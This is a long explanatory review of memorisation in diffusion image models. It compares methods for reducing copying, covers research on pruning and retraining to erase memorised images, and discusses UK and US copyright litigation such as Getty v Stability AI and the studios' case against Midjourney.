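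A lower CLIP score doesn't always mean a worse picture. Most of these prompts are captions of the copied images, so a perfect copy matches its prompt well. A good new picture may score lower because it isn't the picture the caption describes. *Broken Memories* points out that a method can also get a high CLIP score by failing to stop the copy.

Turning down ordinary guidance isn't enough to prevent copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that at a guidance scale of 1, which doesn't amplify the prompt's influence, strongly memorised prompts still gave an average SSCD score of 0.57. GUARD lowered this to 0.40, and gradient adjustment had no visible effect.

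### Why the rankings conflict

Each paper that proposes a method finds that its own method offers the best balance. The papers also rank the older methods differently, partly because they use different prompts. *You Don't Need All That Attention* leaves out every prompt whose original SSCD score is 0.7 or lower, on the grounds that mild cases are easy and improve the average. That leaves 72 prompts for exact copies and 143 for templates in v1.4, and 96 for templates in v2.0. For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the lowest SSCD score among those that kept the CLIP score above a minimum.

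| Method | Exact copies, v1.4 | Templates, v1.4 | Templates, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Random tokens | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
| Gradient adjustment | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Attention rescaling | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Starting-noise adjustment | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

Of the five methods, starting-noise adjustment has the lowest score on v1.4's templates and the second highest in the other two columns. Any average over a mixture of prompts therefore depends on the proportion of each kind.

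Papers also differ in what they compare the pictures with. Kim and No state that they measure similarity to the picture that the unmodified model makes, not to the training image. This probably explains why random tokens scored 0.70 in their tests on Webster's 500 prompts, while the unmodified model scored only 0.54 against the training images in tests by Joo and colleagues. On the same prompts, Kim and No's own method scored 0.39 and attention rescaling scored 0.20. Some of that difference may arise because replacing the padding changes a picture less when there was no copy to remove.

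The choice of comparison picture can't explain all the differences in scores. Gradient adjustment scored 0.51 on exact copies in Kim and No's tests but 0.115 in the table above, even though the unmodified picture and the training image are nearly the same for exact copies. The papers don't explain this difference, which may come from the settings or the code.

Reported scores differ even for unmodified models. For the 219 prompts of v2.0, Joo and colleagues report an average SSCD score of 0.29, and Lian and colleagues report 0.63. They used different versions of the SSCD network, but their scores for v1.4 nearly agree (0.54 and 0.51), so the gap more likely arose because they compared the v2.0 pictures with different training images.

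Nobody has yet tested the 2026 methods side by side. At a CLIP score of 0.259, Lian and colleagues' projection has an SSCD score of 0.158, and Joo and colleagues' smoothing has a score of 0.184. But Lian and colleagues also reported a lower SSCD score for the unmodified model than Joo and colleagues did, by about the same amount, so these figures give no reason to prefer either method.

### Running time

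Lian and colleagues timed seven methods on 500 samples with v1.4. Attention rescaling took 1,090 seconds and their own projection method took 1,115. Gradient adjustment took 1,490 seconds, the search for smoother starting noise 2,075, starting-noise adjustment 2,385, random tokens 2,765 and reversed guidance 5,420.

Other teams report different timings, and again the order from fastest to slowest partly differs. The table gives seconds per picture on v1.4, with Lian and colleagues' totals divided by 500.

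| Method | Lian and colleagues | *You Don't Need All That Attention* | *Broken Memories* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 7.6 | 1.74 |
| Random tokens | 5.5 | 7.6 | 1.75 |
| Attention rescaling | 2.2 | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| Gradient adjustment | 3.0 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Starting-noise adjustment | 4.8 | 12.1 | not tested |
| Smoother starting noise | 4.2 | not tested | 50.5 |
| Reversed guidance | 10.8 | not tested | 3.4 |
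| Head projection | 2.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GUARD | not tested | 11.0 | not tested |
| Latent correction | not tested | not tested | 1.76 |

The absolute times depend on the hardware, but hardware can't explain why attention rescaling is the fastest method in one column and the slowest in another. Rescaling needs very little arithmetic, so a slow result probably reflects inefficient code. Adding random tokens should also add almost no time, as two of the three teams found.

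Some differences come from the methods themselves. Adjusting the embedding or the starting noise requires computing gradients through the whole denoiser. On v1.4, this raised memory use from 6.2 gigabytes to 12.7 for the embedding and 14.4 for the noise. GUARD needs a third prediction at every step but hardly any extra memory.

### Templates and newer models

The most discouraging results in the GUARD comparison (second column) are for strongly memorised templates in v1.4, where no method brought the average SSCD score below 0.47. Even these scores are probably too low, because SSCD undercounts template copies. Lian and colleagues report that their projection lowered the score for templates from 0.43 to 0.15, but a starting average that low means many of their prompts hardly copied anything to begin with.

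Attention rescaling has a problem with templates. It blocks the end token, but *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that in v2.0 this token gets no more attention with template prompts than with ordinary ones, and gets less in the early steps.

GUARD's settings also depend on the kind of copy. GUARD searched for them separately for exact copies and templates, and for each model, using a repulsion strength of up to 2 on v1.4 and between 2 and 6 on v2.0. A service doesn't know in advance which kind of copy a new prompt might trigger, so it would have to use compromise settings. Many of Webster's prompts lead to the same images, which also makes it easy to tune a method to the test set.

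A setting that works well on one model may not work as well on another. Joo and colleagues compared two settings of their method on v1.4, and the one that shares attention evenly among the words had less copying and a better ImageReward score. They then applied both to DeepFloyd IF without further tuning. There, the even setting lowered the number of template copies only from 56 to 54, while the other setting roughly halved it.

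Two teams have tried their methods on Stable Diffusion 3. They started from Webster's 500 prompts and kept those that gave an SSCD score above 0.3, which left 32 prompts for Lian and colleagues and 39 for *You Don't Need All That Attention*. The projection lowered the average score from 0.34 to 0.22, and GUARD lowered it from 0.34 to 0.17. A score of 0.34 is closer to a loose resemblance than to a copy, so the tests show that the methods run on the new architecture but provide little evidence of whether they stop copying there.

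### Ordinary prompts

Almost all prompts people type are harmless, so even slight damage to ordinary pictures could outweigh the benefit. The more targeted methods seem to do little damage on average. Lian and colleagues found no meaningful change in CLIP score or FID on 500 ordinary captions. Kim and No tested 1,500 prompts and saw the CLIP score fall from 0.35 to 0.34. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports no significant difference on 200 prompts, but only for the weakened attention, not for GUARD as a whole.

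An average can hide failures on individual prompts. Joo and colleagues leave the end token at full strength because, when they removed it, a prompt for a baby produced a group of people. On DeepFloyd IF, their method lowered the ImageReward score for 16 ordinary prompts from 0.59 to 0.30.

A service can limit the harm to ordinary pictures by first testing whether a prompt is likely to cause copying. Joo and colleagues measured the size of the prediction gap at the first step and applied their method only when the gap was large. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, the test caught 58% of Webster's prompts. The average SSCD score fell from 0.55 to 0.35, or to 0.21 when they applied the method to every prompt. Ordinary pictures hardly changed on average, although those from flagged prompts became slightly worse.

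The detector does worse here than when its inventors tested it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught 76% of memorised prompts with one picture and one step. Joo and colleagues caught 52%, and Lian and colleagues report 34% for the same method. Much of the shortfall may come from prompts on Webster's list that don't reliably produce copies, because there is sometimes no copy to detect. But a service that relies on the 76% figure could leave many memorised prompts untreated.

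### Filtering prompts and finished pictures

Some services filter prompts. According to *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" because its model reproduced a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. Other wordings still produced the picture, and the ban also blocked harmless requests that contained the word.

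An output filter checks the generated image rather than the prompt, so the prompt's wording doesn't matter. The service would use SSCD or a similar network to compute and store a descriptor for every image it wants to protect. After each generation, it would compute the new image's descriptor, find the nearest stored one, and withhold the image if the similarity passes a cut-off.

Comparison with the training set may be feasible in real time, although Lian and colleagues consider it impractical. Webster, Simon and colleagues searched LAION for duplicates at a rate equivalent to thousands of look-ups per second on a single machine, though the compression that made this possible also produced some false matches.

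False alarms would be harder to deal with than speed. Based on Somepalli and colleagues' test of v2.1 with users' prompts, a filter with an SSCD cut-off of 0.5 would withhold about 1.2% of pictures, some only because of a plain texture or a similar style. A cut-off of 0.7 would withhold fewer but let more partial copies through. A copied face or sofa in a new setting can fall below either cut-off, because the descriptor covers the whole picture. Catching it would require comparing regions, which would take much more computation.

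The filter also works only on finished pictures, as *Broken Memories* notes, so withholding a copy wastes a full run. Trying again with another seed seldom helps with a memorised prompt, so the service would have to combine the second attempt with one of the other methods or refuse the request. Testing the prediction gap avoids the wasted run and needs no stored images, but it can't identify which image the model is about to copy.

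A filter can protect only the images on its list. A developer can include its whole training set, while a company that runs someone else's model may not know what the training set was. Such a company could still list works whose owners have complained, or the few hundred images that researchers have already extracted. This would block copies of those images with little effort, but copies of other memorised images would still get through.

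Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave these safeguards out, because filters and changes to the sampler are separate pieces of code and replaced padding is a single setting. *You Don't Need All That Attention* acknowledges that generation-time methods don't remove anything from the weights and that someone with access to the weights can still retrieve the memorised images. These methods can therefore protect a hosted service, where users see only the finished pictures, but not an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion.

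## Can a memorised image be erased from a finished model?

Developers can stop a finished model from copying an image in response to a known prompt, but removing the image from the weights is much harder. Two early methods switched off small parts of the network and seemed to work, but a later test recovered most of the images. Retraining the whole denoiser works better, but the developer has to know which images to remove.

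Open-weight models need a permanent change, because their users can disable any safeguard that works during generation. Retraining without the images would be the surest remedy, but it costs too much to repeat for every complaint. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a site hosting a LoRA has an additional problem, because it has only the weights and so can't tell which training images the LoRA may have memorised.

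### Switching off neurons

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons that trigger a copy in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their method, NeMo, searches the value layers of cross-attention, which turn the text embedding into the values that each region of the latent receives. Memorised prompts make a few neurons in these layers respond unusually strongly. NeMo compares a neuron's response $a$ with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary prompts:

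$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If a neuron normally responds at 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a response of 0.5 gives a score of 6.

NeMo first switches off every neuron that scores above 5 or below −5. It then checks whether the first denoising step is still unusually similar across ten seeds, which is a sign of copying. If so, it lowers the cut-off by 0.25, also switches off the neurons with the strongest responses, and checks again, until the similarity falls to a normal level. Many of the neurons switched off by then have nothing to do with the copy, so NeMo tests switching them back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those whose return would restore the similarity.

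The final sets were small, with a median of 4 neurons for prompts that produce replicas and 21 for templates. For 28 prompts, a single neuron was enough. Two neurons in the first layer, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the replica prompts. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the median SSCD score for replicas from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Ordinary pictures did not become noticeably worse even with 750 neurons off.

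### Removing individual weights

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, instead removed single weights from the feed-forward layers, which process the latent after attention. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models by deleting their least important weights. Wanda scores the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, by

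$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert H_j\rVert_2$$

where $H_j$ lists the values of input $j$ across a set of prompts. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 1.5 with an input of size 1 scores only 1.5.

Chavhan and colleagues used the scores for the opposite purpose, to delete the most important weights. They computed the scores for memorised prompts and selected the top 1% of the weights leading to each output. They then set a selected weight to zero if it also scored higher with the memorised prompts than with an empty prompt.

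Chavhan and colleagues found largely the same weights with ten different sets of ten memorised prompts, and deleting the weights found with one set also reduced copying from the other prompts on Webster's list. They conclude that memorised images share a small "subspace" of the model. This is less certain than it seems, because many of Webster's prompts produce the same few images, so a test prompt may copy the same image as a prompt used to find the weights. Comparing with an empty prompt also doesn't distinguish weights that matter for copying from weights that matter for prompts in general.

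In another experiment, Stable Diffusion v1.5 was fine-tuned on a dataset in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. The model reproduced 8 of the 100 before pruning and none afterwards.

### The images come back

Kowalczuk and colleagues, a group that included all five of NeMo's inventors, tested both methods in a paper for ICML 2026. They looked for altered text embeddings (lists of numbers that need not correspond to any written prompt) that would make the pruned models reproduce the images again.

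The table gives the share of replicas that the pruned models still reproduced on at least one of ten seeds. Before pruning, the share for v1.4 was 0.98.

| Method and model | Original prompts | Altered embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo, v1.4 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Wanda, v1.4 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| NeMo, v2.0 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Wanda, v2.0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The v2.0 figures are based on only 32 images.

This result would mean little without a control. A text embedding for v1.4 contains 59,136 numbers and the latent only 16,384, so a long enough search over embeddings can make the model produce almost any picture.

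Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore limited the search and also ran it on never-memorised images. It reproduced none of them (2% in another version of the results). The pruned models still produced the memorised images far more easily, so their weights must have kept information about those images. This contrast depends on keeping the search short, because a search three times as long also reproduced a quarter of the never-memorised images.

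The search also needs the original image as its target, and a different method, which searches for actual words, recovered no images after pruning. Pruning is therefore useful against ordinary users, as Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't satisfy someone who wants their photograph deleted from the model, and it may not settle whether the weights legally count as a copy.

Heavier pruning does remove the images, but it damages the model. When Kowalczuk and colleagues deleted 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1%, altered embeddings brought back only 1% of the replicas, but the FID rose from 16.86 to 37.34, and pictures made from reworded versions of the memorised prompts matched their text less well.

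### Is a memorised image stored in one place?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local, and give three arguments.

Their first argument is that the triggers for an image are scattered. They started from 100 random text embeddings and adjusted each until it produced the same memorised image. All 100 succeeded, and the adjusted embeddings were farther apart than the random ones. This shows that a trigger can lie almost anywhere among the possible inputs, but many inputs could still lead to information stored in one place in the model.

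The second concerns activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute as it runs. With the same starting noise, different triggers for one image produced activations about as varied as those from prompts for different images. This is weak evidence about the value layers that NeMo prunes, because they only multiply the text embedding by their weights, so very different embeddings will usually give different activations there, wherever the image is stored. In layers that work directly on the picture, activations varied less between triggers for one image than between different images, especially deeper in the network, so the routes from different triggers to the same image may begin to converge there.

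For the third argument, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo and Wanda on different triggers for the same image and checked whether each method selected the same weights every time. They measured agreement as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 100 weights with 75 in common would score 75/125, or 0.6. Wanda's agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons. It was higher in other layers, largely because they counted a layer as full agreement when NeMo selected nothing in it.

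An agreement of 0.6 is still far above chance, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would score about 0.005. But agreement was about as high between triggers for different images as between triggers for the same image. Most of the shared weights therefore seem to be involved in copying, or in responding to prompts, without being specific to one image. Chavhan and colleagues had interpreted the same kind of overlap as evidence for a shared location.

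Lian and colleagues likewise traced copying to a few attention heads in the first cross-attention layers. The neurons that NeMo links to replicas also lie mainly in the early layers. These findings conflict with those of Kowalczuk and colleagues only if the parts of the model that trigger a copy must also store the image.

These neurons probably don't store the memorised images themselves. Each neuron in a value layer of Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 768 weights, one for each number in a token's vector, so a typical set of four has 3,072, fewer than the 16,384 numbers in a single latent. The neuron for podcast covers is also shared by several different pictures. Most of the detail must therefore come from elsewhere. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already said that the neurons they found only trigger the copying and that other parts of the denoiser carry it out.

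So a particular prompt can depend on a small group of neurons to reproduce an image, even if the image isn't stored in one place. Switching off those neurons stops that prompt from working, but other inputs can still produce the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed this by applying NeMo five times, each time switching off the neurons that the latest triggers used. New triggers still reproduced 99% of the images.

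It is less clear where the images are stored. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that switching off neurons in the convolutional layers did not prevent copying, but this could mean that the images are not stored there or that many neurons share the information. The failure of pruning is good evidence that no small set of weights found so far holds a whole image, but it doesn't rule out a set that neither method can find.

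### Retraining the whole denoiser

Kowalczuk and colleagues' own remedy, adversarial fine-tuning, changes all the weights of the denoiser. For each memorised image, they first use a model pruned with NeMo to make several substitutes with similar content but different details. They then find altered embeddings that still produce the memorised image, and train the denoiser to produce the substitutes instead. If $\tilde{x}_t$ is a noisy substitute and $y$ an altered embedding, the loss is

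$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t,t,y)\rVert^2$$

This is the usual training loss with a different picture. They repeat the search as the model changes, so that training also covers newly found triggers. At the same time, they train on ordinary captioned images from LAION. Without the LAION images, memorisation still disappeared, but the FID more than doubled in five passes through the memorised images.

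With the ordinary images included, five passes were enough to stop v1.4 from reproducing any of the replicas from their prompts. Altered embeddings still brought back 2% of the replicas on v1.4 and 6% (2 of 32) on v2.0.

A search twice as long, starting from random embeddings, still recovered 29% of the replicas from v1.4. This fell to 5% when the researchers also used a longer search during training. A search of that length reproduced 8% of never-memorised images, although it started from their own captions. Erased images were therefore about as hard to recover from the more thoroughly trained model as images it had never memorised. This is the best evidence so far that erasure is possible.

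Adversarial fine-tuning also worked on template copies. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the foregrounds separately, because whole-image SSCD scores miss many of these copies. Altered embeddings restored the foreground in 35% of cases after NeMo, 24% after Wanda and 7% after adversarial fine-tuning, the same rate as for images the model had never memorised.

Retraining improved the FID from 14.44 to 13.61, but other tests showed some damage to picture quality. A network trained on human preferences ranked pictures from five versions of the model (lower is better). The original had an average rank of 2.61, the retrained model 3.19, NeMo 2.97 and Wanda 3.49. Another round of training on 80,000 ordinary images improved the retrained model's rank to 2.74, and the share of replicas that altered embeddings could recover stayed at 3%.

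The computation is affordable. Kowalczuk and colleagues estimate the time on one A100 graphics processor as

$$20N+10EN\ \text{seconds}$$

for $N$ images and $E$ passes. With five passes, each image takes 70 seconds, so their 112 images take a little over two hours. Ten thousand images would take about eight days. A LoRA would need less computation, but it failed to remove the images even after 50 passes. Kowalczuk and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that memorisation is spread out. However, their LoRAs also changed layers throughout the denoiser, so the limit may have been the kind of change a LoRA can make.

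The larger obstacle is that the developer must already have a list of the memorised images. Searches have found only a few hundred for Stable Diffusion v1, and this remedy doesn't remove the rest. *Unconsciously Forget* (2025) tries to avoid needing a list by using only neutral prompts to identify which parts of a model to switch off, and applies this method to FLUX schnell. But it also assumes that a small set of parameters is responsible for copying, so it needs the same test with altered embeddings as NeMo and Wanda.

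### One image or a whole concept

Removing a photograph of a car should stop the model from reproducing that photograph but leave it able to draw cars. Concept unlearning instead tries to stop a model from producing a whole category, such as nudity, a kind of object or an artist's style. If it succeeded, it would remove far too much for someone who only wants one photograph gone.

Concept methods are also poor at removing single images. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried two of them, ESD and Concept Ablation, on the replicas from v1.4. They also tried SISS, which is designed to remove individual training images by training the model to denoise the unwanted image badly while continuing to denoise other images well.

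| Method | Original prompts | Altered embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| SISS | not reported | 0.39 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The researchers suggest that the concept methods fail because they rely on one prompt, or variations of it, and so leave other triggers untouched. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SISS, which needs examples of both copies and new pictures made from similar prompts. The researchers couldn't produce these for 9 of the 112 images, so those 9 stayed in the model. But SISS also had an advantage, because it started from the original model for each image instead of having to remove several in a row.

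A company that receives deletion requests over several years would have to keep changing the same model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, removed 300 portraits one after another from a model that generates faces without prompts. Some images that had seemed gone came back as others were removed, although nobody was trying to recover them. By the end, this had happened to 7.9% of the images initially removed by the SISS method and about half of those initially removed by EraseDiff and ReTrack.

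The images that returned tended to have close variants that the model could still denoise well. For example, if the model's error is 0.10 on the removed image and 0.06 on a slightly altered version, the error drops by 40%. Images with a larger drop were more likely to return, though the drop predicted this only moderately well. Kim and colleagues therefore changed SISS to train against whichever nearby variant the model currently denoises best. With this change, the share that returned fell to 3.1%.

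## What have courts made of memorised images?

Courts have decided very little about memorised images. In the most detailed ruling, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. But the owner of the photographs accepted that the weights did not store the photographs, so the judge didn't have to decide how the law treats a model that can reproduce a claimant's picture.

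Memorisation raises two legal questions. One is whether a generated picture copies a protected work. The other is whether the model's weights are themselves a copy, even if nobody ever generates the picture. A company can deal with an infringing output by blocking the prompt, but if the weights are a copy, every download may infringe.

### Getty's case against Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London in 2023. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith records that Getty dropped two claims at trial. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that training took place in the UK, and the claim about copied outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples.

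The court therefore never decided whether an output had copied a Getty photograph. In a second ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), the judge dismissed the abandoned claims. She had the order state that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

The claim about the weights remained. UK law forbids anyone to import or distribute an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Stability had copied Getty photographs onto servers during training, and Getty argued that this made the weights an infringing copy, whether or not they contained any photograph.

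The judge accepted part of this argument, holding that an article can be intangible, so downloading a model to a computer in the UK can count as importing it. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case which treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. In her view, the weights had never held a copy, because training adjusts them in response to images without storing the images in them.

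She drew on evidence from Professor Brox, Stability's technical expert. He pointed out that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the first Stable Diffusion models fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. He concluded that the weights can't store all the training images.

That is correct, but it doesn't rule out that the models can store a few images. Encoded as latents, the 107 copied images that Carlini and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion v1.4 amount to about 1.75 million numbers, or 0.2% of the model's parameter count.

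The experts on both sides also agreed that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images, and that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures nearly identical to training images. The judge set this out but found no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works. Her ruling therefore concerns photographs that nobody had shown the model could reproduce. Her more general statement that the model doesn't store its training data is harder to reconcile with the experts' evidence.

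A week later, in GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court held that a language model's weights did contain copies of song lyrics that the model could reproduce. Ives, Houston and Barker report in *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* that the court also held OpenAI responsible for infringing outputs from simple prompts. OpenAI intended to appeal, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025).

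### Watermarks in new pictures

Getty did better with its trade mark claims. The preview images on its websites carry a grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, and some pictures from Stable Diffusion show a version of that banner, often distorted, which is a form of local copying. The experts agreed that the model had memorised the watermark from its training images. They explained that the watermark could appear in new scenes because the model had probably been trained on many different photographs that carried it, with different captions. If it had appeared on only one heavily duplicated photograph, the model would have memorised the whole photograph.

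Getty had to prove that each version of the model had produced a watermark for at least one user in the UK. The High Court of Justice considered prompts that ordinary people had used, such as "photo of two girls hugging", and gave little weight to examples generated by using Getty's own captions as prompts.

| Version | Getty watermark shown to a UK user? | iStock watermark shown to a UK user? |
|---|---|---|
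| Stable Diffusion v1.1 to v1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 and v2.1 | Yes | No evidence |
| SDXL and v1.6 | No evidence | No evidence |

The "yes" entries are inferences from examples posted online, Getty's experiments and Stability's own messages, and do not show how often watermarks appeared. Stability's two tests of v2, with 1,000 and 525 prompts, produced only one picture with visible watermarks, which were very distorted. The judge did not accept this as proof that v2 never produces watermarks in ordinary use. By one estimate, people had made 12.59 billion pictures with all variants of Stable Diffusion by August 2023, so even a very low rate could mean many watermarks.

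A watermark had to be clear to infringe a trade mark, and Getty won on only three example pictures. Two were from the first generation of the model and had iStock watermarks. The third, from v2.1, showed a Japanese temple garden and had a Getty watermark. The judge called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

The difference between versions is also modest evidence that filtering training data works. Nobody seems to have filtered out watermarked images for v1.1. From v1.2 on, the developers removed images that a detector rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark, but watermarks still appeared in outputs. The judge inferred that SDXL and v1.6 had better filters, because Getty's staff and lawyers had searched social media and found no watermarked outputs from the released models.

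However, the later models could still produce watermarks. In Getty's experiments, SDXL produced one and v1.6 produced three, mostly from Getty's captions or reworded versions of them. One of the v1.6 prompts contained "Getty Images". The judge set these results aside because she had no evidence that real users typed such prompts. That made sense for the legal question, but a researcher studying what the model has memorised would count them.

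The trial also revealed that a Stability employee wrote in February 2023 that every model then in development, including DeepFloyd and SDXL, was "not releasable" because of problems that included "replicating logos, copyrighted artworks". The employee was describing pre-release versions and gave no rate of copying, but the statement is rare evidence from inside a developer that copying continued after Stable Diffusion 2.

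### The appeal

In December 2025, the High Court of Justice gave Getty permission to appeal on the weights, calling the issue a new and important point on which reasonable lawyers may differ. It refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment had appeared by early December.

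The main question in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, as Jewson (2025) explains, is whether a model has to store a copy to be an infringing copy. Getty relies on the wording of the statute, which refers to how the article was made and doesn't mention what it contains afterwards. Stability replies that the term "infringing copy" includes the word "copy", so something that has never held a copy can't be one.

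Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Getty's reading could make an article infringing if its maker had used an infringing work anywhere in the process, which could expose third parties to liability. The firm also expects Stability to challenge the finding that an article can be intangible. If Stability won on that point, the claim would fail even if the weights did contain copies.

The appeal is unlikely to settle how the law treats memorisation. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* notes that the legal point depends on the trial's factual findings and on Getty's concessions, including those on memorisation. If Getty wins, it will not matter whether the model stores images, because the way Stability trained it would be enough for infringement. A win for Stability would leave open what happens when a copyright owner shows that a model can reproduce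 a particular photograph.

The result matters most for open-weight models. The judge found that people in the UK had downloaded v2 and SDXL many times, perhaps millions. Stability's hosted service, DreamStudio, runs on servers abroad and never sends the model to its users, so Getty accepted that it involved no importation.

### The studios and Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in 2025, and Warner Bros. brought a similar case that the court has joined to theirs. Most of the studios' examples involve characters. Their complaint describes a user who asks for Darth Vader in a particular setting and gets a detailed picture of him. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, also lists Superman, Bart Simpson and Yoda among the characters the studios own.

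A new picture of Darth Vader, like one of Mario, may infringe copyright in the character without copying any one training image. These examples are therefore stronger evidence on the first legal question than on the second, which concerns the weights. A close copy of a film still would be better evidence on the second.

Midjourney's main defence is fair use, a US exception that depends on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. It also asked the court to make the studios reveal how they use AI, arguing that this would show what the industry considers fair. The court refused in June 2026, and Midjourney asked for a review.

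In July, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that it contributes to infringement by its users, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The request was still pending when PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) covered the case in October.

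That report describes an order of 29 September 2026 that could produce much better evidence of memorisation. Midjourney must give the studios' outside lawyers and experts a complete copy of the training data for its image models from v4 to v8 and for its video model. The copy must include captions, metadata and any embedding vectors that Midjourney has kept. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that the company has left nothing out.

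With this data, the studios' experts could search Midjourney for replicas, as Carlini and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion. Outsiders have been unable to run such a search on Midjourney. The experts could also check whether a suspicious picture matches a single film still or only resembles many pictures of the same character. But the order gives the data to one side's lawyers and experts, so the public may learn only what the parties put before the court.

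### The artists and the car photographs

The illustrator Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in California in January 2023. In their first complaint, the artists called Stable Diffusion a collage tool that contained compressed copies of its training images, but conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint and told the artists to explain what they meant by compressed copies.

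The artists' amended complaint cited research in which image models had reproduced training images. It also quoted Stability's chief executive, who had described compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. In August 2024, the judge allowed the copyright claims against Stability to continue, holding that at that stage it did not matter if the model contained the works as mathematical representations rather than as pictures. He did not decide whether the model contains the artists' works, which depends on evidence.

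The extraction research helps the artists show that a model's weights can contain copies, but it doesn't show that Stable Diffusion memorised their own pictures. The executive's description can't be literally true of every training image.

In a newer US case, EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-hosting site Hugging Face over about 104,000 licensed photographs of cars. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), all the defendants except Hugging Face asked the court to dismiss the claims in October 2026. They argue that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look".

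This last argument is strong if the outputs share only lighting and style with EVOX's photographs. It would be much weaker if the outputs reproduced the fixed layout of a particular photograph with a different car, as in template copying.

### Does a model contain what it can reproduce?

The best argument that a model contains a copy of a memorised image is that the details identifying the image must come from the model's weights. The name "Ann Graham Lotz" has 15 characters, too few to describe a photograph in detail. The starting noise is random, and different seeds lead to the same picture when the prompt is strongly memorised. The experts in the Getty case agreed that the model doesn't consult its training data when it runs.

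On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody can find the photograph by looking through the weights. A compressed image file doesn't list its pixels either, and a computer has to reconstruct the picture from it. UK law defines copying as reproduction "in any material form", and US law covers works that people can perceive only with the help of a machine. Supporters can also cite the images that survived pruning, which remained easier to recover than images the model had never memorised.

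The strongest reply is that a model's ability to produce a picture is poor evidence that the model contains it. A long enough search over text embeddings can make a model produce pictures it never memorised, but much of the information comes from the search, because the target picture guides it. If a model contained everything it could be made to produce, its weights would contain pictures that were never in the training data.

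Opponents also cite the size of the weights and evidence that training mostly teaches general patterns. The same weights help to make many different pictures, and researchers have not found a separate set that holds one photograph, so the weights are unlike an archive from which someone could take a single file.

The reply shows that any test has to limit what the user supplies, but it doesn't explain how a short name can return a detailed photograph. The argument that the weights contain the picture is therefore stronger for replicas from short prompts, while the argument from size is stronger for the great majority of training images, which no search has recovered. An owner relying on memorisation would need evidence about their own picture, which Getty did not have. In the United States, an owner who proved that the weights contain a copy might still lose, because the developer could argue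 that making it was fair use.
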